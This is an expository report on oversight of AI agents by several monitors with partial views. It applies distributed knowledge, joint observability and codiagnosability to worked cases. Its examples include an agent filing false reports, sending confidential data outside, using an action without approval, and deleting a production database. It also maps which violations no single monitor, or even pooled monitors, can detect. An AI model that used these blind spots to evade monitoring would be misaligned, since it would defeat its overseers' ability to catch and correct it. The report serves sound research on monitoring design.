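# What a team of narrow monitors can and cannot jointly know about an AI agent

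## Why oversight of AI agents is split among monitors with partial views

Companies that run AI agents usually use several monitors, each of which reads only part of what an agent does. One may read the agent's written reasoning, another its commands, and another the requests from a single customer account. Some misbehaviour is obvious from one part, some can be detected only by comparing two parts, and some stays hidden even then. The theory for distinguishing these cases comes from work in computer science and mathematics on networks of machines, fault diagnosis and secret sharing. Most of the theorems were not about AI, but they apply because monitors, like machines on a network, each have only local information, while the question concerns the whole system.

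### Agents, trajectories, monitors and views

In this report, an AI agent is a language model running in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), describes how the model plans how to make progress on a task, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and starts again. Software around the model turns its text into actions, such as opening a file or sending an email, and turns the results back into text it can read.

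A trajectory, or run, is everything the agent did in one episode: its messages, reasoning, tool calls and their effects. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) defines an activity log as containing all the agent's inputs and outputs. A trajectory also includes the resulting effects on the world, whether or not anyone recorded them. Runs is the set of possible trajectories, and Good is the subset that the rules allow.

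A monitor is a program, model or person that reads some of a trajectory and gives a verdict or a suspicion score. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) builds a monitor from a view (the part of the record it sees), a cadence (the messages at which it gives a score) and a scoring function. Most of the theory needs only the view. The view of monitor i is a function v_i that maps each trajectory r in Runs to v_i(r), which is what monitor i receives. In that paper a view is always part of the record, but it could also be something computed from the record, such as a count of emails sent or a log without its timestamps. In both cases the monitor has no other information about the trajectory. So if v_i(r) = v_i(r′), monitor i must respond to r and r′ in the same way (or with the same odds, if it uses chance), however capable it is.

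Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, tested this limit on language models. An assistant serves two customers from one server. One customer asks for a personal detail, and the assistant states a value, which belongs to that customer in clean runs and to the other customer in leaking runs. Xu drew both values from the same small pool and assigned them by coin toss, so clean and leaking transcripts had identical distributions. Nine models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 50.5% balanced accuracy (the mean of the share of leaks they blocked and the share of clean runs they approved), which is about chance. These are old models, but newer ones would do no better, because Xu's bound limits any monitor of a single transcript to 1/2 + TV/2. TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two distributions of transcripts are, from 0 if they coincide to 1 if they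 never overlap. Here it is 0, so the limit is 50%. Xu then ran each request a second time with the other customer's data changed, and gave the monitors both transcripts and a rule for comparing them. The average rose to 90.0%. Even the complete transcript of a single run was a partial view, because it left out what the server held for the other customer.

### Where the cuts fall

The most familiar way to divide oversight is by channel. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a May 2026 summary from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists four channels that overseers can watch: the model's internal activations, its chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes while working), its external actions, and its messages to other AI systems. The full report, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), rates chain of thought as the most informative signal at present.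 Watching actions alone gives overseers a minimum level of oversight on tasks where a harmful action is obviously incriminating. A channel can also be divided further. In *FinHarness* (2026), a safety system for finance agents, one monitor scores the user's queries and another scores each tool call before the agent makes it. The system takes the higher score as the risk of that step.

Oversight can also be split by how much of an agent's history each monitor sees. The narrowest view is a single action. *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing groups of agents, includes a monitor with this view, a small, cheap model that receives one message or one tool call, with no history and no memory of its own earlier judgements. By default, it blocks anything it scores at 0.5 or above on a scale from 0 to 1. Other monitors read everything up to the present, and the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues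 includes both kinds.

A provider that serves many customers also divides activity by account or session, and sometimes it cannot choose where to divide it. According to notes on Anthropic's *Measuring agent autonomy*, the study's main limitation is that the company cannot reliably link requests from customers' own software into agent sessions. The provider can therefore receive one long run as separate requests, with no reliable way to connect them.

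When several agents work together, each may have its own log and its own monitor. Reid and colleagues point out that planning and deliberation are then spread across many agents and handoffs, so no single log captures the whole chain of reasoning. The problem is worse when the agents belong to different organisations, because each company's logs and monitoring stay within that company and by default nobody combines them.

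Real deployments combine these ways of dividing oversight. A risk report Anthropic published in early 2026 has separate headings for automatic monitoring of Claude Code (the company's coding agent), monitoring of pull requests (proposed code changes), security monitoring, and channels for reports from outside users.

### Why nobody simply reads everything

Oversight is split partly because a language model can take in only a limited amount at once. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how Anthropic monitored a model that operates a computer by itself. One interaction could run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) of mixed text and images, and a monitoring model could review only one interaction at a time. Earlier work cited by Pramod and colleagues found that monitors often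 do better when shown less, so raising the limit would not solve the problem.

Oversight is also split because monitors are specialised. Developers have tended to build chain-of-thought monitors for particular tasks, according to *OwlSight* (2026). Some evidence suggests that giving a monitor a narrow task helps. In a second version of Xu's test, the leaked value was the wrong kind for its field, such as a blood group in place of a delivery address. A twenty-line program caught every leak, while seven language models caught 58.9% on average. The models' average rose to 83.8% when they were also asked, in one added sentence, whether the value was the right kind for the field.

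A monitor with a narrow brief can miss harm outside it. Pramod and colleagues compared monitors that judge the content of a conversation with monitors that judge the agent's actions, on runs where a tool result, such as an email, carried a malicious instruction to the agent. The chance that a monitor scored a harmful run above a harmless one was 0.52 for the content monitors, barely better than a coin toss, and 0.99 for the action monitors. *OwlSight* tries to avoid this trade-off with a single small model that takes the thing to look for as an input. If that approach works widely, specialisation will become a weaker reason for splitting oversight.

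Privacy is different because someone has decided that a monitor should not see certain data. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) recommends that agents log selectively and that operators control access to the logs, which may contain sensitive user data. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* notes that some developers keep logs only for limited periods. OpenAI and Anthropic offer approved customers agreements under which the companies store no data by default. Better monitors will not remove this obstacle, but people can sometimes work around it. Reid and colleagues mention a 2025 trial by Swift, the interbank messaging network, in which thirteen banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns without sharing their customers' data.

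The volume of agent activity is another reason oversight is split. Agents act faster than people can follow, and Reid and colleagues describe how reviewers who face a stream of approval requests scrutinize them less and less until they approve by reflex. Companies respond by filtering what people review. According to a security blogger's reading of *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), roughly half of the tokens from agent software reach a monitor that reads both prompt and response, a second stage removes false alarms, and about 50 trajectories a week reach human researchers. Those researchers see whole trajectories, but only the ones that an earlier, narrower monitor flagged as suspicious.

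### Factored cognition and factored oversight

The divisions described so far seem forced by circumstance, but there is also an argument for dividing work on purpose, which predates today's agents. In Ought's *Factored Cognition*, a project under way by 2018, researchers asked whether people could solve hard problems by combining small contributions from workers who do not know the big picture. Their thought experiment started with the questions a person can answer in fifteen minutes at a computer. It then allowed that person to delegate up to a hundred tasks to fast copies of themselves, each of whom also had fifteen minutes and could delegate up to a hundred more. The researchers asked which problems could be solved this way and which could not. Factored cognition is the general name for schemes that break a large piece of thinking into many small, nearly independent tasks.

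Factored oversight applies the same idea to monitoring an AI agent. It divides the agent's trajectory into pieces, gives each piece to a monitor that doesn't need to understand the rest, and combines the monitors' verdicts.

Oversight is split among monitors in the hope that small pieces are easier to judge. *Task Decomposition*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, gives the example of summarising a book. Checking a summary of the whole book requires knowing the book, but almost anyone can check a summary of one paragraph. A later tutorial from Ought adds that when a system is built from steps people understand, they can supervise each step instead of only the final result. Much agent misconduct can be judged in small pieces. For example, Reid and colleagues cite a Replit coding agent that deleted a live production database, and a monitor that reads only commands has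 a fair chance of recognising that.

The standing objection is that harm can lie in how the pieces interact. A researcher at ARC, the Alignment Research Center, illustrates this with a deliberately bad plan for checking a neural network, which is to inspect each neuron separately and declare the network honest if none is deceptive. A single neuron cannot be deceptive, so every network would pass. The plan fails because deception, like any other kind of thinking, lies in how the components work together. The researcher concludes that the pieces must be not only simple but also unable to coordinate towards a bad outcome. One way to make this precise is to require that they be independent of each other. CeSIA's chapter, which is sympathetic to decomposition, also lists independence as a requirement for a good decomposition. The two sides therefore agree on the condition, though they can still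 dispute how often it holds.

Monitors that each see only part of an AI agent's activity can miss harm that shows only when the parts are combined, and this happens often enough to matter. The benchmark by Pramod and colleagues includes 582 harmful tasks that a user has split into three to thirteen requests, none of which achieves the harmful goal alone. Reid and colleagues point out that agents can each pass their own safety tests and still fail as a system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists a similar difficulty for overseers, which is that signals may emerge only in aggregate or be scattered across a system's components.

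Anthropic met the problem when it first let its model Claude operate computers. Sumers and colleagues give the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user might be testing the site's interface or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with clicks that no interested customer made. A single click looks the same either way, so a classifier that scores each interaction separately has little evidence to tell them apart, and adding up its scores does not recover the information each score left out. Anthropic instead had a model summarise each interaction and then summarise the summaries, usually for one user at a time. The example also shows that the length of a trajectory is a choice. If each interaction counts as one trajectory, a click farm contains no forbidden trajectory. There is something to forbid only when the trajectory covers the account's whole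 activity. Sumers and colleagues discuss click farms more as a concern than as a finding. Apart from the activity of known testers, the most harmful conduct they had seen in actual use was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

### Four small cases

Monitors with partial views can still check a rule about a single act, such as "never delete this database", as long as one of them sees that act. Rules that relate one act to another are harder to check, and splitting the view affects them in different ways. Four invented cases, small enough to work through by hand, show these differences. Each case has two monitors that read their own parts of the trajectory without error, so anything they miss results from their partial views.

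| Case | One monitor sees | The other monitor sees | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential file | Which file the agent read | Where the agent sent data | Reading a confidential file and sending data outside |
| False report | What the agent reported | What the agent did | A report that does not match the deed |
| Approval count | Approvals | Uses of the approved action | More uses than approvals |
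| Approval order | Approvals | Uses of the approved action | Use first, approval afterwards |

In the confidential-file case, the rules allow the agent to read confidential files for work inside the company and to send other material out, and forbid only the combination. The last two cases have the same two monitors and differ only in the rule.

The obvious remedy in all four cases is pooling, which means bringing the monitors' views, or messages computed from them, together in one place. But the context limits, privacy rules and volume that led companies to split oversight also hinder pooling. Companies would therefore benefit from knowing which misbehaviour a team of monitors cannot detect without pooling, and what pooling requires.

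## Individual, distributed and common knowledge

If monitors don't pool their information, what the team can detect depends on what each monitor knows, and proving much about that requires an exact definition of knowledge. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) defines knowledge for processors that send each other messages over a network, and most computer scientists who study distributed systems use its definition. The definition also applies to AI monitors because it requires only a set of possible runs and a view for each member of the group.

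Two trajectories are indistinguishable to a monitor if they give it exactly the same view. The monitor knows a fact if the fact holds in every possible trajectory that it cannot distinguish from the actual one. In symbols, for a fact φ and an actual trajectory r:

K_i φ holds at r if φ holds at every r′ in Runs with v_i(r′) = v_i(r).

Suppose a monitor sees only that an agent sent three emails. It knows that the agent sent at least two, because that is true of every trajectory with this view. It does not know whether a customer received one, because some trajectories with three emails include a customer and others do not. (Halpern and Moses define knowledge at a moment within a run. For monitors that judge a finished trajectory, the run alone is enough.)

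Under this definition, a monitor can know only what is true, because the actual trajectory is always among those that fit its view. This assumes that Runs includes every trajectory that can occur. If Runs omits one, a monitor may "know" something false.

### What a group can know

A group can know something in several senses, which differ in how many trajectories have to agree.

| Notation | Meaning | φ must hold in every trajectory that … |
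|---|---|---|
| D φ | φ is distributed knowledge | fits all the monitors' views at once |
| K_i φ | Monitor i knows φ | fits monitor i's view |
| E φ | Everyone knows φ | fits at least one monitor's view |
| C φ | φ is common knowledge | a chain of steps connects to r, where each step joins two trajectories that some monitor cannot distinguish |

The last row is equivalent to the usual description of common knowledge, in which everyone knows φ, everyone knows that everyone knows φ, and so on without end. Everyone knows φ if φ holds in every trajectory one step away from r. Everyone knows that everyone knows φ if φ also holds in every trajectory two steps away. Each extra "everyone knows that" adds a step, so φ is common knowledge if it holds in every trajectory that can be reached from r in a finite number of steps.

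The order of the four notions follows from the table. Any trajectory that fits all the views fits monitor i's view. Any trajectory that fits monitor i's view fits at least one view, and is therefore one step from r. So each row's set of trajectories to check contains the previous row's, and a fact that holds throughout a set also holds throughout any subset. Hence C φ implies E φ, E φ implies K_i φ, and K_i φ implies D φ. Van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues (2015), in *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief*, note that none of these implications can be reversed in general once the group has more than one member. Halpern and Moses add a level, "someone knows", between "everyone knows" and distributed knowledge. They also note that the levels can coincide. If all the processors read one shared memory and know only what is in it, whatever one of them knows is common knowledge. The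 same would be true of monitors that all read one complete log.

Halpern and Moses show that a group's distributed knowledge equals what a single reader would know if that reader's view consisted of all the members' views. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues illustrate this kind of knowledge with two mothers, Alice and Betty, whose daughters are each at either the playground or the library. Each girl has promised to phone her mother if she is at the playground without the other. Neither girl phones, so Alice can conclude that if her daughter is at the playground, Betty's is too, and Betty can conclude the reverse. Neither mother knows that the girls are together, but it follows from their two conclusions combined.

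### The confidential-file and false-report cases

In the confidential-file case, one monitor sees which file the agent read and the other sees where it sent data. If each view has two possible values, there are four trajectories.

| Trajectory | File read | Data sent | Status | Fits the file monitor's view | Fits the destination monitor's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | Confidential | Outside | Forbidden | r1, r2 | r1, r3 |
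| r2 | Confidential | Inside | Allowed | r1, r2 | r2, r4 |
| r3 | Ordinary | Outside | Allowed | r3, r4 | r1, r3 |
| r4 | Ordinary | Inside | Allowed | r3, r4 | r2, r4 |

Suppose the agent breaks the rule, so that r1 is the actual trajectory. The file monitor cannot exclude r2, in which the agent used the confidential file inside the company, so it does not know that the run is forbidden. The destination monitor cannot exclude r3, in which the agent sent out something harmless, so it does not know this either. Only r1 fits both views, so it is distributed knowledge that the run is forbidden.

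The other three trajectories show the remaining gaps between the levels. In r2 the destination monitor knows that the run is allowed because it sees data stay inside the company, but the file monitor does not know this. In r3 the file monitor knows that the run is allowed and the destination monitor does not. In r4 both monitors know, but this is not common knowledge. The file monitor cannot exclude r3, where the destination monitor could not exclude the forbidden trajectory r1. The file monitor therefore does not know that the destination monitor knows the run is allowed. Chains like this one, from r4 to r3 to r1, connect all four trajectories, so only what holds in all of them is common knowledge.

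What the monitors know also depends on which trajectories are possible. If the agent had no use for confidential files inside the company, r2 could not occur, and the file monitor would know from a confidential read alone that the run was forbidden. A company can sometimes give a monitor knowledge by restricting the agent instead of widening the monitor's view. If the company is wrong that r2 cannot occur, the monitor will raise a false alarm when it does.

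In the false-report case, suppose each monitor sees one bit. The report monitor sees whether the agent reported that it did a task (1) or that it did not (0), and the deed monitor sees whether the agent did the task (1) or did not (0). With the report bit written first, the possible trajectories are 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the rules forbid 01 and 10. The report monitor cannot distinguish 00 from 01, or 10 from 11, and the deed monitor cannot distinguish 00 from 10, or 01 from 11. Each of these pairs contains one allowed and one forbidden trajectory, so neither monitor ever knows whether the trajectory is allowed, although the two bits together always determine it.

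This is worse than the confidential-file case, where at least one monitor could clear every innocent run, because here the monitors cannot clear even an honest agent without pooling their information.

The definition also does not allow degrees of knowledge. If confidential reads often precede external sends, a file monitor's record of such a read may provide good grounds for suspicion, but even strong suspicion does not count as knowledge if any innocent trajectory fits what the monitor observed.

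### Combining views or exchanging statements

The table defines D by intersection, keeping only the trajectories that no monitor can exclude. A second definition is based on communication. It counts φ as distributed knowledge if φ follows logically from all the statements that individual monitors know, taken together. The two definitions can give different results when the monitors' language cannot express what they have observed.

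In the false-report case, the two definitions disagree if the monitors can talk only about whether the run is allowed and who knows what, with no words for the report or the deed. The report monitor can say "I don't know whether the run is allowed", and the deed monitor can reply "I don't either, and I knew that you didn't". Such statements are true in all four trajectories, so the monitors learn nothing however many they exchange. Whether the run is allowed is then distributed knowledge under the intersection definition but not under the communication definition. The definitions agree again if the monitors gain words for the report and the deed.

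*Group Knowledge Isn’t Always Distributed (Neither Is It Always Implicit)* (van der Hoek, van Linder and Meyer, 1995) gives a six-state example of the same problem. In one state, two agents know exactly the same statements, so neither has anything to tell the other, yet under the intersection definition the pair knows a fact that neither agent knows. The paper also proves that this cannot happen if there are finitely many states and every two states differ on the truth of some statement. *Exploring Logical Perspectives on Distributed Information and its Dynamics* (Roelofsen, 2005) later characterised exactly the models in which the problem does not arise.

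Van der Hoek and colleagues doubted that group knowledge is much use if no communication can bring it out. They imagined three computer scientists who have each proved one part of a theorem. If the three had no way to combine their parts, it would be odd to say that the proof was distributed among them. One reply is that people and machines can share information without putting it into sentences. *Varieties of Distributed Knowledge* (Galimullin and Kuijer, 2024) mentions pointing at possibilities, merging databases and merging neural networks as examples.

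Both definitions are useful for monitors. The intersection definition assumes the fullest possible sharing, so if a team cannot know something under that definition, no form of pooling will help. The communication definition better suits monitors that exchange messages in a fixed vocabulary, which may lack a word for the detail that matters.

### Twelve variants

Galimullin and Kuijer classified definitions of distributed knowledge by whether members share statements or share information without language, whether each member contributes one statement or possibly infinitely many, whether members speak at once or in turn, and whether one member or all of them must learn the fact. Only twelve combinations make sense, and many of these are equivalent. This leaves five distinct notions, listed here from hardest to easiest to satisfy.

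| What members may share | Who must learn the fact | Number of variants |
|---|---|---|
| One statement each, at once or in turn | One member or all | 4 |
| Infinitely many statements, at once or in an ordinary endless sequence | All | 2 |
| Infinitely many statements, at once or in an ordinary endless sequence | One member | 2 |
| A sequence that can continue even after infinitely many turns | One member or all | 2 |
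| Information without language (the intersection definition) | One member or all | 2 |

Each notion implies the ones below it and none of those above it. The first row is equivalent to the communication definition.

Taking turns makes no difference in the first row, because a monitor can state a conditional at the start instead of waiting to hear from the others. Suppose monitor a knows p and monitor b knows that p implies q. Monitor b can announce q only after hearing from a, but it can say "if p, then q" at the start, and the two monitors' statements together have the same effect. For a similar reason, it doesn't matter whether one member or all must learn the fact. A member who would learn φ from the others' statements can add to its own statement "and if what you are telling me is true, then φ".

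The trick fails when the members need infinitely many statements. Galimullin and Kuijer describe two agents who each know an endless list of yes-or-no facts, and a fact r that is true only if the two lists agree at every position. If both agents recite their whole lists, both learn r. A single statement can mention only finitely many positions, so one statement each is never enough. In another of their examples, one agent also knows a rule for interpreting the lists that the language cannot express. Only that agent learns the answer, because the agents speak simultaneously and it has no later turn in which to share it. Sequences that continue past infinity provide that later turn, but they do not help monitors like those in the false-report case with the tiny vocabulary, who have nothing informative to say at any turn. This is why the last two rows differ.

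These distinctions disappear in most real monitoring. If logs have a maximum length, Runs is finite. If the monitors' language can also describe every trajectory, each monitor can state in one sentence exactly which trajectories fit its view, and together those sentences rule out every trajectory that doesn't fit all the views. The hardest notion to satisfy then coincides with the easiest, so all twelve agree. The practical question is whether the monitors' language is rich enough to describe every trajectory.

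Galimullin and Kuijer exclude from that vocabulary only statements that mention distributed knowledge, because sharing them would make the definition circular. They give a six-state model in which, without this restriction, the definition would allow "p is distributed knowledge" to be either true or false.

### Distributed knowledge is hypothetical

A violation is distributed knowledge when a reader of all the views could conclude that it happened, whether or not such a reader exists. In r1 the violation is distributed knowledge even if the file log and the network log sit in different systems and nobody compares them. Halpern and Moses use "fact discovery" to mean turning distributed knowledge into knowledge that some member has. Their example is deadlock, in which processes all wait for each other and none can continue. The deadlock is distributed knowledge from the start, but no single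 processor knows of it without a detection algorithm.

Ågotnes and Wáng (2016) argue in *Resolving Distributed Knowledge* that it is a mistake to describe distributed knowledge as what the members would know after talking, which is roughly how van Ditmarsch and colleagues describe it. Ågotnes and Wáng's counterexample is a sentence of the form "p is true and monitor a does not know it". In r1, let p be "the run is forbidden" and let a be the file monitor. Only r1 fits both monitors' views, and both halves of the sentence are true in r1, so the whole sentence is distributed knowledge. But the file monitor can never know it, because as soon as the destination monitor shares its view, the file monitor learns that the run is forbidden and the second half becomes false.

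Ågotnes and Wáng suggest thinking of distributed knowledge as the knowledge of an outsider who has access to what every member knows. For example, an auditor who reads both logs the next day can know that the agent broke the rule and that the file monitor missed it. Galimullin and Kuijer make the related point that distributed knowledge is backward-looking, because members who combine what they know can find out what was true before they combined it.

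To describe actual sharing, Ågotnes and Wáng introduced a "resolution" operator, R_G. The formula R_G φ means that φ is true after the members of group G have shared everything with each other. Each member of G can then exclude any trajectory that at least one member could exclude before. Everyone outside G knows that the sharing took place, but can exclude only what they could before. With this operator, the awkward sentence "p is true and a does not know it" cannot be true after sharing if a belongs to G.

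The two ideas agree for ordinary facts about the trajectory and differ only for facts about what the monitors themselves know. Ågotnes and Wáng prove that R_G K_i φ is equivalent to D_G R_G φ for any member i of G, where D_G is the distributed knowledge of G. Sharing information does not change what the agent did, so if p is a fact about the agent's conduct, R_G p is equivalent to p, and R_G K_i p is therefore equivalent to D_G p. This means that after full sharing, each member knows whether the run was allowed if and only if that was distributed knowledge beforehand.

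Under this operator, it also matters who meets whom, and when. Suppose monitors 1 and 2 share everything, and then monitors 2 and 3 do. Monitors 2 and 3 end up with all three views, but monitor 1 never gets monitor 3's, so two overlapping meetings can't replace one meeting of the whole team. Ågotnes and Wáng prove that distributed and common knowledge coincide once the whole team has shared everything in one meeting. *Learning What Others Know* (2021) examines what happens when only some members share. In one three-agent model, a certain fact can't become common knowledge among all three if only one pair talks, because every agent has to share with someone. In other models, very limited communication is enough. These results all assume that messages arrive and that everyone knows they do, which matters when monitors have to act together.

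### Monitors that reason imperfectly

So far we have assumed that every monitor knows all the logical consequences of its view. Logicians call this logical omniscience, and no real monitor has it. Halpern and Pucella's *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* gives the example of a codebreaker who cannot factor a large number. Under the standard definition, the codebreaker still knows the factors, because they are the same in every possible trajectory. Halpern and Moses accept that, under their definition, a processor may know facts that it is unaware of and has never computed.

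Halpern and Pucella compare four ways to drop the idealisation: list the statements an agent knows, limit its knowledge to statements it is aware of, let it consider logically impossible situations possible, or define its knowledge by what some algorithm computes. The last fits monitors best. The algorithm returns "yes", "no" or "?" for each statement, and it is sound if it returns "yes" only when the agent knows the statement in the standard sense. So if a monitor does not know in the standard sense that a run is forbidden, no sound algorithm working from the same view will return "yes" for that statement.

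Impossibility results therefore still hold, since they depend only on two trajectories giving a monitor the same view. Halpern and Moses often treat each processor's complete history as its view when proving that something is impossible, because processors that cannot do it with all that information cannot do it with less. The equivalent for a monitor is to include in its view everything it ever received, even what it has since forgotten.

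Under these results, a monitor that lacks knowledge in the standard sense can still be right some of the time. For example, a file monitor that flags every confidential read will catch r1, but it will also flag r2, which is innocent. How often such a monitor is right depends on how common each trajectory is.

Possibility results are less secure. Proving that a monitor knows a run is forbidden means proving that this follows from its view, but a real monitor may fail to draw the conclusion. In Xu's second test, for example, language models missed many leaks that a short program could identify from the same transcripts. Similarly, a proof of distributed knowledge shows that the pooled views settle a question, but a real reader of those views may miss the decisive detail in a long log.

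When the members of a group reason imperfectly in different ways, intersecting the states that each considers possible can underestimate what they could work out together. *Group Knowledge and Individual Introspection* (Crescenzi, 2024) gives an example with two possible states and two people, Carol and Bob. Carol reasons perfectly but cannot tell the states apart. Bob knows when the first state holds. When the second holds, he considers both possible because he fails to notice that his own uncertainty rules out the first. Intersecting what Carol and Bob consider possible in the second state therefore leaves both states. But if Bob tells Carol everything he knows, she will notice that he does not know the first state holds, and infer that it must be the second.

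The apparent failure of this impossibility result for imperfect reasoners comes from intersecting the conclusions that members draw instead of their views. Bob's information differs between the two states, even though he does not make full use of it, so intersecting views gives the right answer. A monitor that reliably raises an alarm in one situation and stays silent in another is in Bob's position, since a colleague who knows how it works can learn something from the silence.

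Crescenzi's main theorem also casts doubt on the idea that distributed knowledge is what one well-informed reader would know. The people in the model differ in how well they notice what they know and don't know, and the order in which they draw inferences can change their conclusions. If one member of a group can reproduce every inference the others make, it is enough for everyone to report to that member. In groups with no such member, everyone has to report to two members, who think through what they have heard and then exchange their revised conclusions. For oversight, this means that sending every log to the best monitor may not be enough, because two monitors with different blind spots can together reach a conclusion that neither would reach alone, even if it had every log.

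## When one monitor can tell, when only the team can, and when nobody can

Distributed knowledge concerns what a team could work out about one trajectory. A company choosing its monitors needs conditions that cover all of Runs, because any of those trajectories could occur. Two such conditions come from the study of discrete-event systems, which models machines and networks as sequences of events. *Undecidable problems of decentralized observation and control* (Tripakis, 2001) introduced joint observability, which holds if the monitors' combined views are always enough to determine whether a trajectory is allowed. *Decentralized Observation of Discrete-Event Systems* (Tripakis and Rudie, 2021) added the stricter one-can-tell condition, which holds if, for every trajectory, at least one monitor can determine this alone. Both conditions require only Runs, Good and a view for each monitor, so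 they apply to AI agents without change, although neither paper is about language models.

### Joint observability and the one-can-tell condition

Joint observability holds if some function f, given all n views, is right about every trajectory in Runs:

f(v_1(r), …, v_n(r)) = 1 if r is in Good, and 0 if it is not.

The team cannot always tell allowed trajectories from forbidden ones exactly when some allowed trajectory and some forbidden trajectory give every monitor the same view. If such a pair exists, any function f of the monitors' combined views returns the same answer for both trajectories, so it is wrong about one of them. If no such pair exists, let f return 1 for a combination of views if some allowed trajectory produces it, and 0 otherwise. This f is never wrong, because no forbidden trajectory produces the same combination as an allowed one.

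The one-can-tell condition holds if, for every trajectory r in Runs, at least one monitor knows that r is allowed or knows that r is forbidden. It does not have to be the same monitor each time. Joint observability makes the status of every trajectory distributed knowledge, while the one-can-tell condition means that some monitor knows it individually.

One-can-tell implies joint observability. If joint observability fails, some allowed r and some forbidden r′ look the same to every monitor. When r occurs, no monitor can rule out r′, so none can tell that r is allowed, and one-can-tell fails too.

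The reverse does not hold, because one-can-tell fails even when r matches a different trajectory of the opposite status in each monitor's view. Joint observability fails only when one such trajectory matches r in every monitor's view. Tripakis and Rudie credit this observation to a student, Martijn Goorden, who noticed that joint observability held in one of Tripakis's lecture examples although no single observer could tell.

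### The approval-count case

Tripakis and Rudie separate the two conditions with an abstract example that exactly fits the approval-count case, where the rules forbid more uses than approvals. Write a for an approval, b for a use, and a star for "repeated any number of times, possibly none". Then

Good = (ab)* and Runs = (ab)*b*.

A use immediately follows each approval, and any unapproved uses come at the end. If the agent gets one approval and uses it twice, the trajectory is abb.

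| Trajectory | Approval monitor sees | Use monitor sees | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | a | b | Allowed |
| abb | a | bb | Forbidden |
| abab | aa | bb | Allowed |

The approval monitor cannot distinguish abb from ab, and the use monitor cannot distinguish abb from abab. Both ab and abab are allowed, so neither monitor can tell that the agent broke the rule. Someone with both counts sees one approval and two uses, which no allowed trajectory can produce. Comparing the counts works for every trajectory in Runs, because they are equal in allowed trajectories and unequal in forbidden ones. So joint observability holds and one-can-tell fails.

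Alone, the monitors can judge almost nothing. The approval monitor cannot tell whether there was an extra use, however many approvals it has seen. When the use monitor has seen uses, approvals may have covered all of them or none. The one exception is the empty trajectory, where the use monitor sees no uses and therefore knows that nothing happened, because in Runs every approval leads to a use.

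### Three grades of misbehaviour

The two conditions sort forbidden trajectories into three grades.

| Grade | What is true of the forbidden trajectory | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Detectable by one monitor | Some monitor knows that it is forbidden | Deleting a protected database, if one monitor reads every command |
| Detectable only by pooling | No monitor knows that it is forbidden, but this is distributed knowledge | A confidential read with an external send; a false report; abb |
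| Undetectable even by pooling | Some allowed trajectory gives every monitor the same view | Using an action first and getting approval afterwards |

In the last example, the approval-order case, the allowed trajectory ab and the forbidden trajectory ba look the same to each monitor. The approval monitor records one approval in both, and the use monitor records one use. Combining the two views doesn't distinguish the trajectories, because neither view contains the order of events.

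"Undetectable" here means undetectable from these views. *Decentralized Diagnosis of Discrete Event Systems using Unconditional and Conditional Decisions*, by Wang, Yoo and Lafortune, gives an almost identical example in which a fault occurs only when a comes before b, and one site sees a while the other sees b. The paper classifies the fault as diagnosable by a central observer because that observer sees all the events in order. A company that merges two logs without reliable timestamps has less information, so a proof that central monitoring would work does not show that merging the logs would work.

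A grade applies to a single trajectory, so violations of the same rule can have different grades. Suppose the company never gives more than three approvals in the approval-count case. The use monitor can then identify any trajectory with four uses as forbidden, but it still needs the other monitor's count to judge abb. Restricting the agent, as here, or widening a monitor's view can move a violation to an easier grade, but giving the same view to a more capable monitor cannot.

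### Learning that a fault occurred and learning that none did

The one-can-tell condition requires that for every forbidden trajectory, at least one monitor can identify it as forbidden, and for every allowed trajectory, at least one can identify it as allowed. Engineers who study fault diagnosis treat these two requirements separately. They also account for time, because a hidden fault in a machine usually shows only through its later effects.

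Bollig's lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) define positive and negative diagnosability for a single observer with a detection delay of D steps. A system is positively diagnosable if, whenever a fault occurs, the observer knows D steps later that one has occurred. It is negatively diagnosable if, from step D onwards, whenever no fault has occurred so far, the observer knows that none had occurred up to D steps ago.

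In one of Bollig's examples, a machine emits the signal p at every step. If an error occurs, it emits p once more and then r forever. An observer who sees the first r knows there was an error two steps earlier, so the delay is 2. An observer who has seen only p cannot rule out an error in the current or previous step, but knows there was none earlier. In a variant, the machine can emit p any number of times after the error before it switches to r. The observer still always finds out eventually, but there is no upper limit on the delay. Eventual detection may be of little use for an agent that can do damage quickly.

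With one observer, the positive version (detecting faults) and the negative version (confirming there were none) are equivalent for any given delay. If the observer always detects a fault within D steps and has detected none, then there was none up to D steps ago. If it can always confirm a clean history after D steps, a missing confirmation means there was a fault.

This equivalence does not hold for several monitors that do not communicate. The team version of diagnosability is called codiagnosability. A system is positively codiagnosable if, within D steps of any fault, at least one monitor knows that a fault has occurred. It is negatively codiagnosable if, from step D onwards in any fault-free run, at least one monitor knows that there was no fault up to D steps ago. Bollig uses three small systems to show that neither property implies the other. Each system can be pictured as two lamps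 and two monitors, where each monitor sees only its own lamp and neither sees the fault.

| What the system does | Positively codiagnosable? | Negatively codiagnosable? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens for a while, then a fault occurs, and one step later exactly one lamp flashes | Yes, with delay 1 | No |
| At the first step, either lamp 1 flashes, or lamp 2 flashes, or a fault occurs | No | Yes, with delay 0 |
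| Both lamps flash at the first step, with or without a fault | No | No |

In the system where a lamp flashes after the fault, a monitor that sees a flash can tell that the fault has occurred. If no fault has occurred, neither monitor can confirm this alone, because the other monitor's lamp might already have flashed. Together they could confirm it with a delay of one step.

In the system where a lamp flashes instead of the fault, by contrast, whichever monitor sees a flash can rule out a fault. When the fault occurs, neither monitor sees anything, so neither can rule out that the other's lamp flashed. Wang and colleagues had proved the same result in 2005 with closely related examples.

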